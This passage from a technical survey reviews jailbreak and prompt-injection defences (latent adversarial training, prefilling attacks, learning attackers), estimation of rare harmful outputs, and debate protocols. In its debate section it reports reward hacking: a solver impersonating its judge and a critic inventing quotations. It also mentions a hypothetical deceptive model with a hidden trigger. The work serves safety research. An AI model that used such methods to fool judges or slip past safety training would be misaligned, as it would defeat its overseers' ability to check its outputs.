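LAT is a surrogate that fixes the layers and the size of the perturbation in advance. It would give a certificate if the ball of allowed perturbations contained the activations of every disguised version of a request and if training bounded the inner maximum from above. But gradient search gives only a lower bound, and nobody knows how large the ball should be. Suppose a model refuses whenever a certain weighted sum of its activations is positive, and training ensures that no perturbation in the ball lowers the sum enough to stop a refusal. A rewritten prompt whose activations fall outside the ball may still do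 so. The ball also contains activations that no prompt produces, and guarding against those may make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

The same approach can be applied at the model's input by perturbing the prompt's embeddings. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, compared one such method, CAPO, with ordinary DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. CAPO lowered the success rate of GCG, a gradient-guided search over tokens, from 58.75% to 53.75%. It did better than DPO on two of the four attacks and worse on the other two, so the perturbations added little in this case.

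*Circuit breakers*, a related method, trains the model, without perturbations, so that its activations on a fixed collection of harmful text no longer resemble the original model's. This objective is also a surrogate, because a new attack may produce harmful text through different activations.

### Recovery from a harmful partial answer

Language models write one token at a time and tend to continue what they have started. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If an attacker can supply the start of a compliant answer, which some interfaces allow, the model often completes it.

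Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this through the gradients. If a model assigns probability $p$ to the correct next token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score has size $1-p$. Even before safety training, a language model can continue a refusal once it is given the start, so the later tokens have a higher $p$ and contribute less to training. Their theorem assumes that $p$ gets close to 1. In their measurements it rises only to around 0.5, so the effect is probably real but weaker than in the theorem.

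Qi and colleagues show the model a harmful request with the first part of a compliant answer and train it to refuse from there. Their method sets the position and length of the harmful text in advance. Lyu and colleagues instead place the harmful text somewhere inside a refusal. For each example, they try 32 random positions, pick the one where the model most favors continuing the harmful text over refusing, and train the model to refuse from that point. They describe their objective as a practical surrogate. It isn't quite a min-max objective, because the search maximizes a different quantity from the loss that training minimizes.

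They tested both methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using 50 harmful tokens in training. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

| Training | 50 tokens at the start | 50 tokens inside a refusal | 100 tokens at the start | 100 tokens inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 9.0% | 22.3% | 20.9% | 34.3% |
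| Recovery from the worst of 32 positions | 11.0% | 3.4% | 21.2% | 5.9% |

Each kind of recovery training worked best against the attack used in that training. Doubling the length of the harmful text roughly doubled the success rate of attacks at the start for every recovery method.

Training on the worst position also lowered GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5%. The 34.5% is the original model's rate, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the worst position and how much from the additional safety training.

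### Searching over descriptions of inputs

Some failures have triggers that nobody can produce during training. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. An attacker today could describe that prompt but not write it.

*Relaxed adversarial training* lets the adversary give such a description. Paul Christiano proposed the idea, and Evan Hubinger developed it in 2019. A description $\alpha$ is a condition that an input either meets or doesn't. If $U$ is the event that the model behaves unacceptably on an input from deployment, then

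$$P(U)\ \approx\ \max_\alpha\ P(\alpha)\,P(U\mid\alpha)$$

The first factor, $P(\alpha)$, is the probability that an input meets the description, and the second is the probability of unacceptable behavior if it does. Training adds their product to the model's loss as a penalty. If one input in a million meets a description and the model misbehaves on 90% of those, the penalty is $9\times10^{-7}$. Weighting by $P(\alpha)$ keeps the adversary from winning by describing situations that will almost never occur.

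The product is the probability that an input both meets the description and triggers a failure, so it can't exceed $P(U)$. The maximum equals $P(U)$ if some description covers every failure. The description "any input" does, but then $P(U\mid\alpha)$ is just $P(U)$, and the original problem remains. The method helps only if narrower descriptions make $P(U\mid\alpha)$ easier to estimate.

In the proposal, a more capable overseer estimates both factors. It is built from the model itself, with extra time and tools for inspecting the model's internals. Its estimates can be too high or too low, so the estimated penalty isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound, even though the exact formula gives one. Training on the penalty may also teach the model to satisfy the overseer without becoming safe. Hubinger hopes the overseer can prevent deceptive models from forming, so that it never has to catch one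 that is trying to mislead it.

LAT resembles a crude version of this idea. It uses a ball of activations to stand for all the inputs that would produce them, but it has no counterpart to $P(\alpha)$ and treats every point in the ball as equally relevant.

### Estimating rare failures without an example

Passing many tests says surprisingly little about a model that people will use far more often. Suppose a model has passed $n$ independent tests, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability of at least one failure in the next $m$ uses is then

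$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a language model passes a million tests in a row, the probability that it fails at least once in a billion uses is 99.9%. Changes in how people use the model can make failures more common.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. For transformers with one to four layers, they estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on inputs from a specified distribution. The probabilities ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000.

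One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the target token, then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. The other group, *activation extrapolation*, works without finding such an input. Its strongest method, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), records the final activations on $n$ ordinary inputs and splits each into a part that favors the target token and a remainder. Combining every first part with every remainder gives $n^2$ artificial activations, so 10,000 inputs yield 100 million. QLD estimates the token's probability as the share of these that would produce it.

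QLD assumes that the two parts are independent. If each part has an unusual value on 1% of inputs and the token appears only when both do, QLD estimates a probability of 0.01%. The true probability could be anything from zero, if the unusual values never coincide, to 1%, if they always do.

Wu and Hilton found that both groups of methods beat plain sampling, and that the methods that search for an example did better than the others. They also point out that training a model to lower such an estimate generalizes adversarial training. An adversary helps only when it finds a failure, but an estimator could in principle give a useful gradient without one. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases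 than methods that only run it.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) question how Wu and Hilton compared the methods. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. The adjustment also hid that searches for the rarest tokens often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero.

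Their own method splits a rare event into more common steps. It starts from a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth survive each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. The copies have to follow the real distribution of activations, but the method only approximates that distribution.

Which method performs better depends on how heavily the loss penalizes each kind of error. Under the loss that Wu and Hilton used, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. QLD tends to overestimate, so it can perform better under losses like this one. When both kinds of error were penalized roughly equally, the new method was better on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. In a safety audit, overestimates are usually less dangerous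 than underestimates.

All these results concern single tokens from tiny models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a full-sized model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They do use examples, sampled from a version of the model whose activations they have shifted to make harmful answers common. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

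Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.2 under the altered one. In 500 samples, the altered model gives it about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0005, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the average over all 500 samples is about 0.0001. The original model would probably never give that answer in 500 samples. In the experiments, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

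Angell and colleagues also sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next token, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random samples for each request. Errors by the judge could greatly inflate the second figure, because a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. But the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its errors probably don't explain most of the 74%.

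These estimates apply to one wording of a request, and harmless-looking rewordings can change them by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues therefore use extreme value theory to predict the average and worst risk on new requests. This works for requests similar to those already tested, but an attacker may try requests unlike them.

Another approach is to extrapolate the target model's failure rate from models that fail more often. The post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* does this with a series of interpolated models. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over equal steps, it should be about 0.01% at the next step. The post notes that this pattern is empirical and may not hold in other settings.

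The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to avoid sampling altogether. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. The estimate would come from a formal explanation of the network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says this explanation could be as large as the network and incomprehensible to people.

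So far this works only for random, untrained networks. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) tracks averages, covariances and higher-order statistics through the layers. According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it can sometimes estimate probabilities to within 30% when they are 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with similar computation. The researchers also trained one network to imitate another by minimizing such an estimate, but this did no better than ordinary training.

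None of these estimates is a certificate, because an estimate that is correct on average can still be zero in a run that misses the rare event. The methods that avoid zeros rely on assumptions about the activations that nobody has proved for a trained language model.

### Attackers that keep learning

Wang and colleagues keep the attacker but drop the outside judge. Their training data pair each prompt with a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$. The attacker rewrites the prompt as $x'$ and earns

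$$\log\frac{\pi_D(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_D(y^+\mid x')}-a\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x')}$$

where $\pi_D$ is the defender and $a$ is a chosen weight. The reward is high when the rewritten prompt makes the defender favor the worse answer, especially if the reference policy doesn't. The attacker and defender then take turns training with the DPO loss. On the Mistral model, the share of answers that a safety classifier flagged fell from 5.88% to 0.43%, while a score for general helpfulness slipped from 6.78 to 6.59 out of 10. One weakness is that the reward doesn't check whether the rewritten prompt still means the same thing. If its meaning changes, the "worse" answer may no longer be worse.

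AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues' method, trains the attacker and defender at the same time and does check the meaning. The defender should comply with harmless requests and *deflect* harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. The attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The two models' rewards aren't exact opposites, so the attacker isn't rewarded for provoking gibberish.

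The rewards come from comparisons because, according to Paulus and colleagues, language models compare two answers more reliably than they score them. The attacker writes two versions of a request, and the defender answers each twice. A judge picks the better answer to each version, and the defender trains on these choices with the DPO loss. The judge then compares the two winning answers by the attacker's standard to decide which version was the better attack. A version that changes the request's meaning always loses to one that doesn't.

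Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, the zero-sum self-play method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first three columns give the success rates of stored attacks, and Arena-Hard measures the quality of ordinary answers.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
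| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| AdvGame, scores replace comparisons | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| AdvGame, no weight averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam, but most of the gain doesn't come from the attacker's learning. In the fourth row, the attacker learns only to write in the right format, yet the defender keeps 82–99% of the improvement over the original model. Removing the comparisons did more damage, as did generating the training text with the current models instead of running averages of their weights. These results are good evidence that a fixed source of varied prompts can replace much of what a learning attacker contributes to defense against stored attacks, but they don't show how that defender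 would do against an attacker that adapts to it.

The full version of AdvGame faced such attackers. PAIR, which revises its prompts after reading the replies, succeeded on 45.0% of requests against the original model, 37.2% against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against AdvGame. GCG succeeded on 61.6%, 23.4% and 25.3% against the same three models. GCG can produce unreadable text, which AdvGame's attacker never writes in training, so the protection gained by training against a learning attacker also depends on the kinds of attack it can write.

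Paulus and colleagues also compared AdvGame with published models trained by other methods. One of these methods, LifelongSA, freezes the attacker or the defender while the other trains, then switches. AdvGame started from Llama 3.1 and the others from the similar Llama 3, both with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
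| LifelongSA | 1.3% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 4.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 7.3% | 1.0% | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| LAT | 7.0% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 20.7 |
| AdvGame | 7.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

Sequential training produced the lowest attack success rate on HarmBench, but the resulting model also refused or deflected most of the harmless prompts. LAT, which has no attacker model, matched AdvGame on HarmBench and answered almost as many harmless prompts. It also blocked every DAN attack, while AdvGame barely improved on the original model's 49.3%. AdvGame's clearest advantage was the quality of its ordinary answers. However, it made Llama answer fewer harmless prompts than the original model, which answered 98.8% of them. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weaker attacker that rarely wrote convincing harmless prompts of this kind, so the defender was rarely trained to answer them.

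## Debate: whether the second debater can be removed

A red-teaming attacker supplies hard prompts, many of which can also come from a varied fixed source. The second debater instead points out where the argument for an answer fails, which helps a judge who can't tell whether the answer is right. Removing this debater requires another way to find these failures.

### One proof, a debate, or random questions

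A judge is *efficient* if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class *NP* consists of the yes-or-no questions that an efficient judge can settle by reading one written proof, where every "yes" has a proof that the judge can check. For example, a completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution.

Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play optimally and may take enough turns, an efficient judge can settle every question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes NP and is probably much larger.

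One example is counting primes. Suppose a debater claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6. The judge asks it to split the count, and it answers that there are 4 below 8 and 3 from 8 to 15. The second number is false, so the opponent points to that half, and the debater has to split it again. After four splits, the debater must claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. For a range of $2^{100}$ numbers, about $10^{30}$, the debate takes only 100 splits.

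If there is no opponent and the judge picks halves at random, the debater can hide its whole error in one half at each split. The judge then has a 1 in 16 chance of following the error to the end over four splits, and about a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance over 100.

Shamir proved in 1992 that random questions can replace the opponent. An efficient judge who questions a single prover can decide every problem in PSPACE, just as a judge with two debaters can. The proof uses polynomials to rewrite the problem so that a prover who lies about one value must also lie about almost all the others.

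Let $g(x,y)=x+y+xy$, and suppose the prover claims that the four values of $g$ with $x$ and $y$ equal to 0 or 1 add up to 6. The true total is 5. The judge asks for $g(x,0)+g(x,1)$ as a function of $x$. The true function is $3x+1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, so to defend the total of 6 the prover has to send a different line, such as $4x+1$. The judge then picks a random integer $x$ from 0 to 100 and asks the prover to defend the value of its line there. Two different lines cross at most once, so the prover must defend a false value at least 100 times out of 101. The judge repeats this step for $y$. Finally, the judge computes $g$ at the random point, say $(37, 82)$, and compares the result with the prover's claim.

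Randomness can therefore replace the opponent in principle. But the last step requires a formula for $g$ that can be evaluated at $(37, 82)$, even though the original problem involved only zeros and ones.

### When only people can apply the rule

Shamir's theorem lets a single prover replace two debaters, but its proof requires writing the computation as a formula that also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1. Human judgment has no such formula. A person can say whether a study has a serious flaw, but can't extend that judgment to a study whose features are coded as 37 and 82 instead of 0 or 1. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false when the computation may consult a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it works. The *PCP theorem*, which lets a judge check a specially encoded proof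 by reading three randomly chosen bits, fails for the same reason. Two competing provers can still make efficient checking possible when there is a black box.

If the judge is a trained model, it has explicit code, so Shamir's theorem applies to it. But a single prover would then establish only what that model would conclude, including its mistakes about what people think. The theorem also allows the prover unlimited computation.

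The original debate theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation. *Doubly-efficient debate* shows that the honest debater can win with a limited amount, even if its opponent has no limit. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other names a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of questions people have to answer stays constant however long the argument is. Without the second debater, a judge looking for one wrong step among 10,000 would have to check 9,500 steps at random for a 95% chance of finding it.

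People don't always agree, so a second version works with probabilities. In one example, the first debater reviews the research on caffeine and learning, leaves out a study, and predicts that three-quarters of people would call that study clearly flawed. If the other debater objects, people vote on the study, and the first debater wins if the share is close enough to three-quarters. Many small errors could still add up, so the theorem requires that if no single judgment's probability changes by more than $\delta$, the conclusion's probability changes by at most $K\delta$.

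The number of human judgments then grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, even $K=1$ requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, which is impractical. The theorem also covers only arguments that people could have checked in full, given enough time.

Irving and colleagues compare debate with *amplification*, which has no opponent. A person splits a question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, while other models learn to imitate the splitting and combining. All of this is supervised learning, and in the idealized setting amplification, like debate, can solve any problem in PSPACE.

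Replacing the second debater with subquestions requires people to think of useful ones. In a debate about where to go on vacation, an opponent can immediately name a better destination, whereas comparing 1,000 destinations in pairs takes 10 levels of subquestions. Irving and colleagues suggest training the questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would reintroduce an adversary.

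### An opponent that only gives probabilities

An opponent can also know that an argument is flawed but be unable to find the flaw, which is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that this is false for at least one range but can't tell which.

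In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a probability and says whether it is too high or too low. If the estimator says 0.9 and the prover calls that too low, the prover earns 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. If 0.9 is the correct probability, the prover's average reward is

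$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$$

Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 0.9, and a prover that doesn't know which one is false gains nothing on average by challenging any of them. In a longer debate, the prover splits the chosen subclaim again, and a human judges only the last round. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses.

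A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a correct argument, by giving low probabilities to true subclaims. The protocol therefore needs arguments whose conclusions remain likely when their subclaims are slightly uncertain. An argument is *$\rho$-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. If a conclusion requires all of 100 subclaims, $\rho$ is 100. If it requires only that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, $\rho$ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. A July 2026 revision changed this definition after three of the authors found an error in the main theorem.

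The guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover moves first. The order matters because the proof constructs the estimator by running a fixed prover many times. At every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers correctly with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$, or on more than 95% of questions when $\varepsilon=0.01$.

The conditions require that, on all but a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, the prover can answer every subclaim and the argument is stable, where $d$ is the depth of the debate. Each player's payoff must also be within $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of the best it could get. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\rho=2$ and $d=10$, this is about 0.000005, which is probably far too small to verify in neural network training.

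The estimator may also need a lot of computation. With two subclaims per round and the same numbers, the theorem's upper bound is on the order of $5\times10^{14}$ calls to the prover, multiplied by the length of the question. AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists reducing the estimator's computational advantage as an open problem. It also notes that the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm.

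The protocol rejects a correct answer that has no stable argument, so it loses usefulness before it loses safety. But this protection depends on an estimator close to its best response, and no formula gives one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents to play this game and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

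### Training with and without a critic

The first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, compared random evidence with evidence that opponents choose. A judge had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 74.4% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, although half of those were meant to mislead it. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance, but the judge then only had to compare two digits.

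The debaters in that experiment searched for good moves but weren't trained. A model trained with rewards from a frozen judge can learn to exploit the judge's systematic mistakes, which is called *reward hacking*. This resembles overoptimization of a learned reward, except that here the reward comes from a model that reads and evaluates each answer.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style math problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of held-out problems by itself. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In debate, it also read a critique, which the trained model wrote in a second role. The judge voted eight times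 on each solution. If six votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

How accuracy changes after its peak matters more, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when the peak occurs and so need a method that stays near it without early stopping. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

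Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A judge that accepts 68 of 70 correct solutions and 28 of 30 wrong ones is right 70% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.09. The coefficient fell steadily during training in the baseline but remained stable for much longer in debate.

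Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could by itself postpone reward hacking, which weakens the comparison. Slowness alone doesn't easily explain why accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, but a baseline at the lower rate would be more convincing.

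The statistics are also less certain than they look. The figures pool three baseline runs and four debate runs with different settings, and the true-answer figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it assumes repeated attempts at the same problem are independent.

They also compared solvers and critics from different points in training, and saw no clear cycling.

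### What the critic learned

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long texts. The main runs so capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will hack the judge unless something restricts it. But a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

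Even with the limit, the critic didn't become honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by late training it rarely conceded. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems.

A further test trained critics on the true answers. A critic that only had to classify solutions as correct or incorrect learned to do so, but one that had to convince the frozen judge of the true verdict improved slowly. The model could evidently detect many errors that it couldn't get the judge to accept, which may be one reason debate stayed below 77.3%.

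Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critique made the judge more reliable and almost restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge. Early runs with the stronger judge showed no benefit from a reply.

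Several attempts to do without a learning critic failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, reward hacking set in faster than in the baseline. Requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then declined faster. Runs with a frozen critic gave results similar to the baseline or worse, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. These runs are the most direct evidence against replacing the second debater with a fixed one, but they are preliminary and lack detailed results.

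A concurrent experiment on easier math problems went less well. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver still became more accurate, which is possible as long as correct solutions earn more reward on average than wrong ones. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns four times as much on average. A developer who only wants better solutions might tolerate such a judge, but couldn't rely on its verdicts for anything else.

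### Critics that don't learn

The research group Arcadia Alignment published a cheaper experiment in 2026 that supports the opposite conclusion. The group replaced training with *best-of-N selection*, which samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The debaters were existing models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model judged every combination, which let the group vary how strongly it selected for persuasive solutions, critiques and replies.

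On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, so the judge's mistakes mattered even before any critique was added. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this. Selecting the strongest critiques brought no significant further gain on programming, formal proofs or visual puzzles. Replies to the critiques hurt on formal proofs but helped on programming and puzzles, where debate also did better than giving the solver more thinking tokens.

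The main analysis used only 28 problems, and its estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, so it could have missed a small benefit from a better critic. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that critic optimization may matter only on harder questions or after the solver has learned to exploit the fixed critic.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, went further and removed the conflict between the players. Their critic may agree or disagree with the solution, so it is closer to an assistant than an opponent. They also did no training, and measured only how well a weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions. A follow-up, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added math problems. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions:

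| Task and models (debaters / judge) | Solution only | Solver also argues | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Math, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Math, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
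| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped in five of the eight cases, compared with letting the solver argue for its solution unopposed. The baseline matters because the unopposed arguments made every judge worse on math. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate clearly helped in four cases. A single critique, without further replies, gave nearly all of the benefit.

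According to their first paper, a critic helps under two conditions. It must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims, not merely summarize them. A developer with some labeled examples can test both conditions before relying on a critic.

The judges' checking was far from perfect even where the critic helped. On one measure, the judge in the larger Qwen pair scored 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of that drop is probably because critics make their mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. A critic that learned to exploit this trust could do a lot of harm.

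### People and models as judges

Debate is ultimately meant to help people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics. About half started with a false belief about the topic. In the basic experiment, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 assigned to opposite sides, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

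The improvement is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start below 50%, so even random second guesses would have raised its accuracy. The percentages match groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, the 9-point difference between their final accuracies could easily be due to chance.

Debate had mixed effects on model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, reading a debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. A second debater can therefore fail to correct a judge's systematic error, and may even strengthen it.

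### Why the experiments disagree

The most important difference is probably training. Selecting the best of 20 responses can make a behavior at most 20 times as common. If the solver impersonates the judge in one response out of 100,000, selection raises that to at most one in 5,000. Reinforcement learning made the solver do this in nearly every response. A critic that handles the starting model's errors well may therefore fail against a solver that has trained against it for thousands of steps. This would reconcile Arcadia Alignment's results with the failure of Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics. A direct test would be to train the same solver with no critic, a frozen critic and a learning critic, keeping the judge, word limit and learning rate the same.

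The critic's freedom to agree also matters. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic's verdict is informative in itself, so a judge can improve by copying a critic that classifies better than it does. In Kenton and colleagues' game, the critic always gains from a rejection, so its disagreement carries little information. The judge has to examine the objection, which makes its ability to check details more important. The critic's incentive to object is also consistent with the spurious objections in the concurrent experiment and the invented quotations that appeared once Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge.

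The two experiments also differed in how much the models could still improve. In the concurrent experiment, the model could already solve most of the problems before training, and the critic had little left to learn about finding real errors. Kenton and colleagues suspect this affected the result, because the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to make the task harder. The problems Kenton and colleagues used were hard enough that both the solver and the critic could still improve.

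Studies that assign sides measure whether a judge can recognize the truth when one debater must argue against it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported this improvement for debates about reading comprehension in which a model often had to defend a wrong answer. Carro and colleagues also assigned sides. By contrast, the solver in Kenton and colleagues' game may choose any answer, so debate can also succeed by making the solver right more often, which leaves the critic fewer errors to find.

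## Checking the replacement: what is lost when the adversary stops adapting

In debate, a frozen critic seems to lose much of its value once the solver has trained against it for long enough. But freezing an adversary sometimes loses nothing, depending on whether the replacement covers a whole set of attacks or only a sample of them.

### Inside the stated set

An exact reformulation or a certificate that covers every member of a set also covers whichever member an adaptive attacker chooses. Even an attacker that knows the model's weights and learns from many failed attempts can do no better than the maximum over the set, which the bound already accounts for.

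A linear classifier with weights $(2,-1)$ gives the class 1 input $(0.5,\,0.5)$ a margin of 0.5. By the earlier margin formula, changes of up to 0.1 per coordinate reduce the margin by at most 0.3, so no attacker who stays within that limit can flip the prediction. Changes of up to 0.2 per coordinate can reduce it by 0.6, which moves the input to $(0.3,\,0.7)$, where the margin is −0.1 and the prediction flips.

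A stored attack can hide this weakness. Suppose the developer saved the worst change of size 0.2 against an earlier classifier with weights $(2,1)$. That change lowers both coordinates. Against the new weights, it reduces the margin by only 0.2, to 0.3. The new classifier looks safe, but an attacker who recalculates the change for the new weights succeeds.

Some systems built around language models also have guarantees over a stated set. They defend against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a proof that injected text can't authorize an action. In tests on 30 scenarios, no adaptive attacker managed to authorize an action this way, even with inside knowledge of the defense.

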